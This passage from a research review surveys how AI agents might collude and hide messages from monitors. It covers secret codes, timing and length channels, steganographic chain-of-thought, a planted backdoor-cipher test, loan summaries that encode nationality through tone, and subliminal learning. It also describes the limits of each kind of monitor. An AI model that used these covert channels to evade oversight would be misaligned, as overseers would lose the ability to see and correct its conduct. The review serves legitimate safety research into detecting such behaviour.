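The detector's threshold is set using groups of agents known not to collude, so that it wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of them. Ghanem would test the detector against agents that know its design and keep changing their secret code to evade it, because doing well against one fixed code is weak evidence that it will detect the next one.

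Ghanem also uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how well any such detector can perform. If D is the divergence in nats between innocent and collusive behaviour over everything the monitor observes, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most √(D/2), which is 5 percentage points at D = 0.005. If the messages provide independent evidence, a monitor that observes only a quarter of the colluders' messages gets at most a quarter of the divergence, which lowers the limit to 2.5 points.

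Ghanem infers from this that detection fails below some rate of hidden communication. That rate can't be a fixed number of bits per round. D keeps growing as the monitor watches an imperfect code, so even a slow signal may become detectable later, whereas D stays at zero for a code that preserves the distribution, even at high rates.

The design has no measured results yet. All the performance figures in Ghanem's paper are placeholders, labelled as such, for experiments still to come.

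Measurements on a simpler kind of collusion are not encouraging. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents, all instances of Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence did not support. Groups of colluders also had a private channel the monitor could not see.

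Before the vote, monitors that read the public discussion caught 10% to 25% of these attempts at collusion, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one discussion in 100 involved collusion, about four out of five alarms from the best monitor would be false. Two language models acting as judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it, so most of their apparent ability to detect collusion came from seeing the result.

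The main problem was a lack of evidence in the public discussion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, but they would still be worth detecting. Mohsin and Rahman also built a detector that used every member's public position in every round, but it caught only 5% of attempts.

Classifiers that read the agents' internal activations did much better, detecting up to 86%, but they mostly detected that an agent had received the instruction to collude, whether or not it obeyed. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the context, the AUROC for telling colluders from agents that had refused fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A classifier trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse caught 45% of attempts. Neither kind of classifier would help Ghanem's platform, which has no access to the companies' models.

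A monitor can also compare what agents say with what they do. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a team a private channel but did not tell them to collude. The team's tasks included dividing up software jobs. The researchers calculated how much more each agent could have gained by choosing differently while all the other agents' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if this missed gain was smaller for its members than for the other agents.

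The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models, but a language model that read the conversations gave collusion scores at least one point higher with the channel, on a scale from 0 to 5, in only two. The actions may have revealed collusion that the messages hid, but the evidence is weak, because chance alone would raise the advantage in about half of the models if the channel had no effect. When the pair had instructions to maximise its own reward, both measures rose in 15 models. Sometimes agents planned collusion in their messages but didn't act on the plan, so messages alone can also exaggerate the problem.

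Nakamura and colleagues' method requires the monitor to know which agents might be working together. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents found partners through clues in ordinary public discussion, and monitors that saw the full conversation missed many of these contacts. A stricter monitor might catch more of them but would also flag more legitimate teamwork.

### Timing, length and whether a call is made

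An agent can also signal without changing its wording. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system that controls what agents can do, lists three such channels. An agent can vary the time between its calls to other programs, the length of its output, or whether it makes a call at all. The table shows how much information each could carry in a simple case where the receiver can tell all the options apart and the agent uses them equally often.

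| Channel | Example | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A reply after 1 to 8 whole seconds | 3 bits per reply |
| Length | A message of 201 to 456 characters | 8 bits per message |
| Whether a call is made | An optional call, made half the time | 1 bit per opportunity |

In practice, irregular network delays reduce the number of reply times the receiver can tell apart. An optional call also carries less information if it is normally rare, at most 0.47 bits per opportunity when it is made one time in ten.

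Zhao and colleagues propose that a trusted gateway hold requests and release them in fixed time windows. If every reply leaves at the end of an eight-second window, timing differences within the window disappear, but the agent can still choose which window to use. The gateway also pads each message to a multiple of a fixed block size, so its length can signal only through the number of blocks. In the example above, blocks of 512 characters would make all the messages the same length.

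Whether an agent makes a call is harder to disguise. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how many calls an agent may make, which narrows the channel without closing it. Closing it would require the agent to make the call at every opportunity, even when the task doesn't need it. Time windows delay every request, and padding increases traffic. *AgenticOS* is a conceptual design, and Zhao and colleagues do not measure how much leakage or delay would remain.

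Pandey and colleagues' limit of 0.028 bits covers only the content of the forwarded message. If the trusted program forwards each message immediately, an agent that can choose between two distinguishable delays can still send one bit through timing, about 36 times as much. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts the remaining leakage through timing, tool calls, tokens and actions separately and adds it up. In this example the total would be just over one bit, nearly all of it from timing, so restricting the wording further would barely reduce it.

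## Hidden messages in a model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help a monitor catch a model planning something harmful, but only if the monitor can understand it. A model could in principle hide messages to itself there, because it rereads its own text as it writes. Regenerating the text from the same random seed would not expose these messages, as with any leak that comes from the model itself.

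A model needs the text for long calculations in which each step depends on the one before, because it passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can reuse intermediate results from earlier positions, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. The model normally writes subtotals in plain figures, but it could also record them in its choice of synonyms, which a monitor would probably overlook.

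### Messages, illegible notes and disguised reasoning

Suppose a model is writing a holiday plan while secretly following a list of instructions that turn a switch on and off. It could use the text in three ways:

| Behaviour | What the monitor sees | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | A normal plan that opens with "First" for on or "To begin" for off | Pick words to fit an answer it already knows |
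| Illegible reasoning | "Sun moon moon sun" | Work out each state from the last one in a private notation |
| Hidden reasoning | A normal plan in which the opening of every sentence records the switch's current state | Work out each state from the last one while writing a sensible plan |

Capacity is the main limit on a hidden message. At 0.39 bits per token, the average surprisal that Karvonen and colleagues measured on Qwen3-30B, 10,000 tokens of reasoning can hold about 3,900 bits. That is also plenty for hidden reasoning. Recording the switch's state after each of 1,000 instructions takes at most 1,000 bits, or about 2,600 tokens.

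Using a hidden record to reason is harder than writing one, because at every step the model has to read the last state back from the text, update it, and find words that record the new state and still suit the plan. A wrong word in a hidden message may corrupt only one bit, but in hidden reasoning every later step builds on the mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time, only 37% of 100-step calculations are free of errors. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models had much more trouble learning to compute inside innocent-looking text than learning to hide a message there.

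### No certified sample of innocent reasoning

The classical definitions of security compare suspicious text with innocent text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody has a certified sample of innocent reasoning. To collect one, a researcher would first have to know which chains of thought hide something, which is what the sample is needed to find out.

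Another model's reasoning is a poor baseline for detecting hidden messages, because normal reasoning differs a lot between models and training methods. The suspect model's own past output doesn't work either. If the model learned to encode messages during training, its past output contains the same code, so the divergence between its past and current output is zero.

Some monitors instead use a second model to judge whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This can miss a well-hidden signal, which looks normal, and can flag strange text that is only a harmless by-product of training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage from OpenAI's o3 with very odd word choices, and nobody knows whether it encodes anything.

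### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure what a text enables its readers to do. Simmons's prisoners hide their messages because they want to escape, so a hidden message that works should eventually change what Bob does. The warden can't use Bob to test what he learns from a letter, but a company monitoring its own model can run such tests as often as it likes because the model itself is the decoder.

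The test uses a task with known answers, such as a set of mathematics problems. The suspect model answers each question immediately, once without its earlier reasoning and once with it. The increase in accuracy is the value of the reasoning to that model:

I = accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it

A trusted comparison model, equally able but without the code, takes the same test. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

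Δ = I(decoder) − I(outsider)

The normalised gap divides this by the decoder's gain:

Δ / I(decoder) = 1 − I(outsider) / I(decoder)

For example:

| Reader | Accuracy without the reasoning | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Outsider | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 20 percentage points and the normalised gap is 20/30, or two thirds, so the outsider gets only a third of the benefit the decoder gets from the same text.

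Value can be measured by something other than accuracy, and on a task other than the one the model was working on. The full definition uses the best result each kind of reader could achieve, but actual tests have to rely on prompting, which may not bring out everything a model can do. A test raises a false alarm if prompting understates what the outsider can do, and misses a real code if it understates what the decoder can do.

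Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. With 400 independent questions, the 20-point gap in the example has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is easy to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 2-point gap as clearly would take about 40,000 questions.

This approach can detect a code that leaves the text's statistics unchanged. Range coding with rotation has zero divergence for an outsider, but Bob still learns something from the letter that the outsider doesn't. The gap also depends little on the number of hidden bits, because one bit that answers a yes-or-no question can produce a large gap, while thousands of bits that are irrelevant to the test produce none.

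The test works only if the monitor can show the same text to both readers and safely observe what they do with it. The hidden information must also affect the answers during the test, so there may be no gap if a model stores an instruction for next month.

### Tests with planted codes

Current models have only limited ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created the codes themselves. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B solved problems and then reread its own reasoning in plain English. The outsider saw the same reasoning with some of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the outsider was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. Because the model never had to use the cipher itself, this test checks the measure and not the model's ability to hide its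 reasoning.

In the second test, models learned real codes through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The task was to follow a series of coin flips and name the final side. One version of the model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another also used "East" for heads and "West" for tails, and a third had no code.

| Writer and decoder | Outsider | Decoder's gain | Outsider's gain | Normalised gap |
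|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No code | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No code | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |

The outsider is missing two codewords in both of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different. An outsider that already has "Sun" and "Moon" can follow part of the reasoning and may infer the rest. Counting unfamiliar words therefore can't replace measuring what the outsider can do with the text.

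In the third test, which was closer to sabotage, GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, using 2,000 to 6,000 training examples. It then wrote programs with a backdoor that only a secret input would activate, and both readers tried to find that input in the reasoning. The gap between the two readers grew with the number of training examples for every outsider tested.

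In the coin-flip test, the gap shrank as the outsiders spent more tokens studying the text, and they more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads. Anwar and colleagues also trained a small model to paraphrase the four-codeword reasoning, rewarding it for shrinking the gap and penalising it if the decoder's answer changed. Its paraphrases nearly closed the gap by making the reasoning readable to the outsider, whereas ordinary paraphrasing may just destroy a code.

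A test can miss a code entirely if it uses the wrong task. Rot13 changes letters but not digits, so an outsider could still solve mathematics problems using the numbers in the encoded reasoning, and the gap was close to zero. On the same texts, the gap was much larger when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. Monitoring therefore requires several tasks, each aimed at a specific danger.

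### When the code is public

A model can also signal through a code that any reader can understand. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. In the training data, the right answer was always to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The model could not mention nationality, so it learned to describe Welsh applicants warmly and English ones coldly.

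With the summaries, both the trained model and the original one predicted the decision with 88% accuracy. This was a gain of 11 points for the trained model and about 22 for the original, which gives a normalised gap of −1. The gap is negative because the original model started from a lower accuracy, so it doesn't mean that the original was better at reading the summaries.

By this measure, the summaries contain no steganography, because any capable model can read their tone. They still lead to discriminatory decisions, so a company that looked only for a positive gap would miss the problem. The code may also become private later. In the earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, on which this one was modelled, much longer training replaced the public code with one that gave the trained model an advantage.

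### A fair comparison model

The gap is meaningful only if the outsider is about as capable as the decoder. A weak outsider may fail to follow a difficult but honest proof, which looks the same as failing to read a code. A weak outsider can also make the gap too small. When Anwar and colleagues used the small model Qwen2.5-3B as the outsider in the Rot13 test, the gap was negative for lightly ciphered text because the small model had more to gain from any help with the problems.

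They suggest repeating the test with several outsiders of different ability. If the gap remains with very capable outsiders, a code becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in skill. But the strongest models have few equals to compare them with, and a suspect model may deliberately answer badly when given its own reasoning, which reduces its gain and so narrows the gap. Keeping the outsider's identity secret makes this harder, because the model doesn't know how badly it must do to match the outsider.

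A close relative of the suspect model is the best match in ability, but it may also be able to read the code. In the backdoor test, outsiders based on GPT-4.1, the same model that had learned the cipher, had smaller gaps than outsiders based on GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 outsiders may have decoded part of the text because they have similar tendencies to the model that wrote it. Or the GPT-5 outsiders may have had stricter safety training that made them more likely to refuse to extract the secret.

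### Do related models share a code?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, which suggests that models with the same origin can pass on a trait without agreeing on a code. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
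2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 remain.
4. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on these numbers.
5. The student answers 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training it on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves raised that share to as much as 50.4%, even though a monitor reading the numbers would have seen nothing about wolves.

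The signal seems to lie in a minority of the digits. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the effect disappeared when the student skipped the tokens that it and the teacher would have predicted differently. One hypothesis is that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so an instruction to favour wolves also makes certain digits more likely. Training a copy to favour those digits would then strengthen its preference for wolves.

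If this is right, a common origin should matter, because unrelated models would have different links. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1, so a common origin isn't always enough.

The effect is also fragile. The students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The size of that set depends on a number called the rank. The wolf effect peaked at rank 32, fell to 20.8% at rank 8 and almost vanished at rank 512. It also disappeared when training changed all the model's weights. In training, the student had seen a standard system prompt telling the model that it is Qwen. Removing that prompt at rank 32 cut the share from 50.4% to 12.9%.

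Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose which training method it uses.

Subliminal learning is an extremely slow communication channel. If a teacher could choose among eight animals and the student always picked up the right one, 10,000 lists of numbers would carry 3 bits. The student also has to train on the lists, whereas a model that rereads its own reasoning does not change its weights. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence that related models share associations, not that they share a code they can read without training. It is a more direct concern for companies that train new models on the output of older ones.

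### Replacing the reasoning with paraphrases

Anwar and colleagues planted the codes in their tests. In 2025, Anthropic looked for codes that might have arisen on their own in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the model hid part of its working in its word choice or layout, rewording the text should destroy that part and make the reasoning less useful.

The obvious test for hidden messages is to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it and have the model continue from the paraphrase. In early trials, this seemed to distract the model. Even without paraphrasing, asking it to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%.

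Anthropic took 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. It then trained one copy of the base model from which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built on the original solutions, and another on the paraphrases. The two copies solved almost the same share of problems on a standard mathematics test.

A copy that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered, and the extra computation from a longer text could not explain the benefit. One of Anthropic's researchers assumed that the paraphrases had weakened any link between wording and later reasoning by at least a fifth. On that assumption, hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50.

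This is good evidence that the early model did not depend heavily on a fragile code to solve mathematics problems, but weaker evidence about codes in general. Anwar and colleagues point out that a code may survive paraphrasing, in which case both copies could learn it. Or the base model may fail to learn the code from 10,000 examples, so neither copy benefits. Either case produces the same null result as honest reasoning.

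A difference between the copies would also have been hard to interpret, because a paraphraser can drop a necessary step or write in a style that is harder to learn. The steganographic gap avoids these problems by testing the original text on the model that wrote it, but it requires a fair outsider for comparison.

The choice of mathematics also limits the result. The model had plenty of room to reason, and hiding how it solved an equation had no benefit. A code would be more useful to a model that is under pressure to keep its reasoning short, or one that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning.

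### How readable reasoning remains

By late 2026, the clearest change was that models could leave more out of their written reasoning. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and gave a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model solved so many of the tasks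 that its limit was hard to measure.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this control as low across leading models. In the institute's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being asked.

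OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the two trends to different parts of training. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and so can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

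OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra found that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down has less need to hide messages in its written reasoning. The steganographic gap cannot detect reasoning that never appears in the text.
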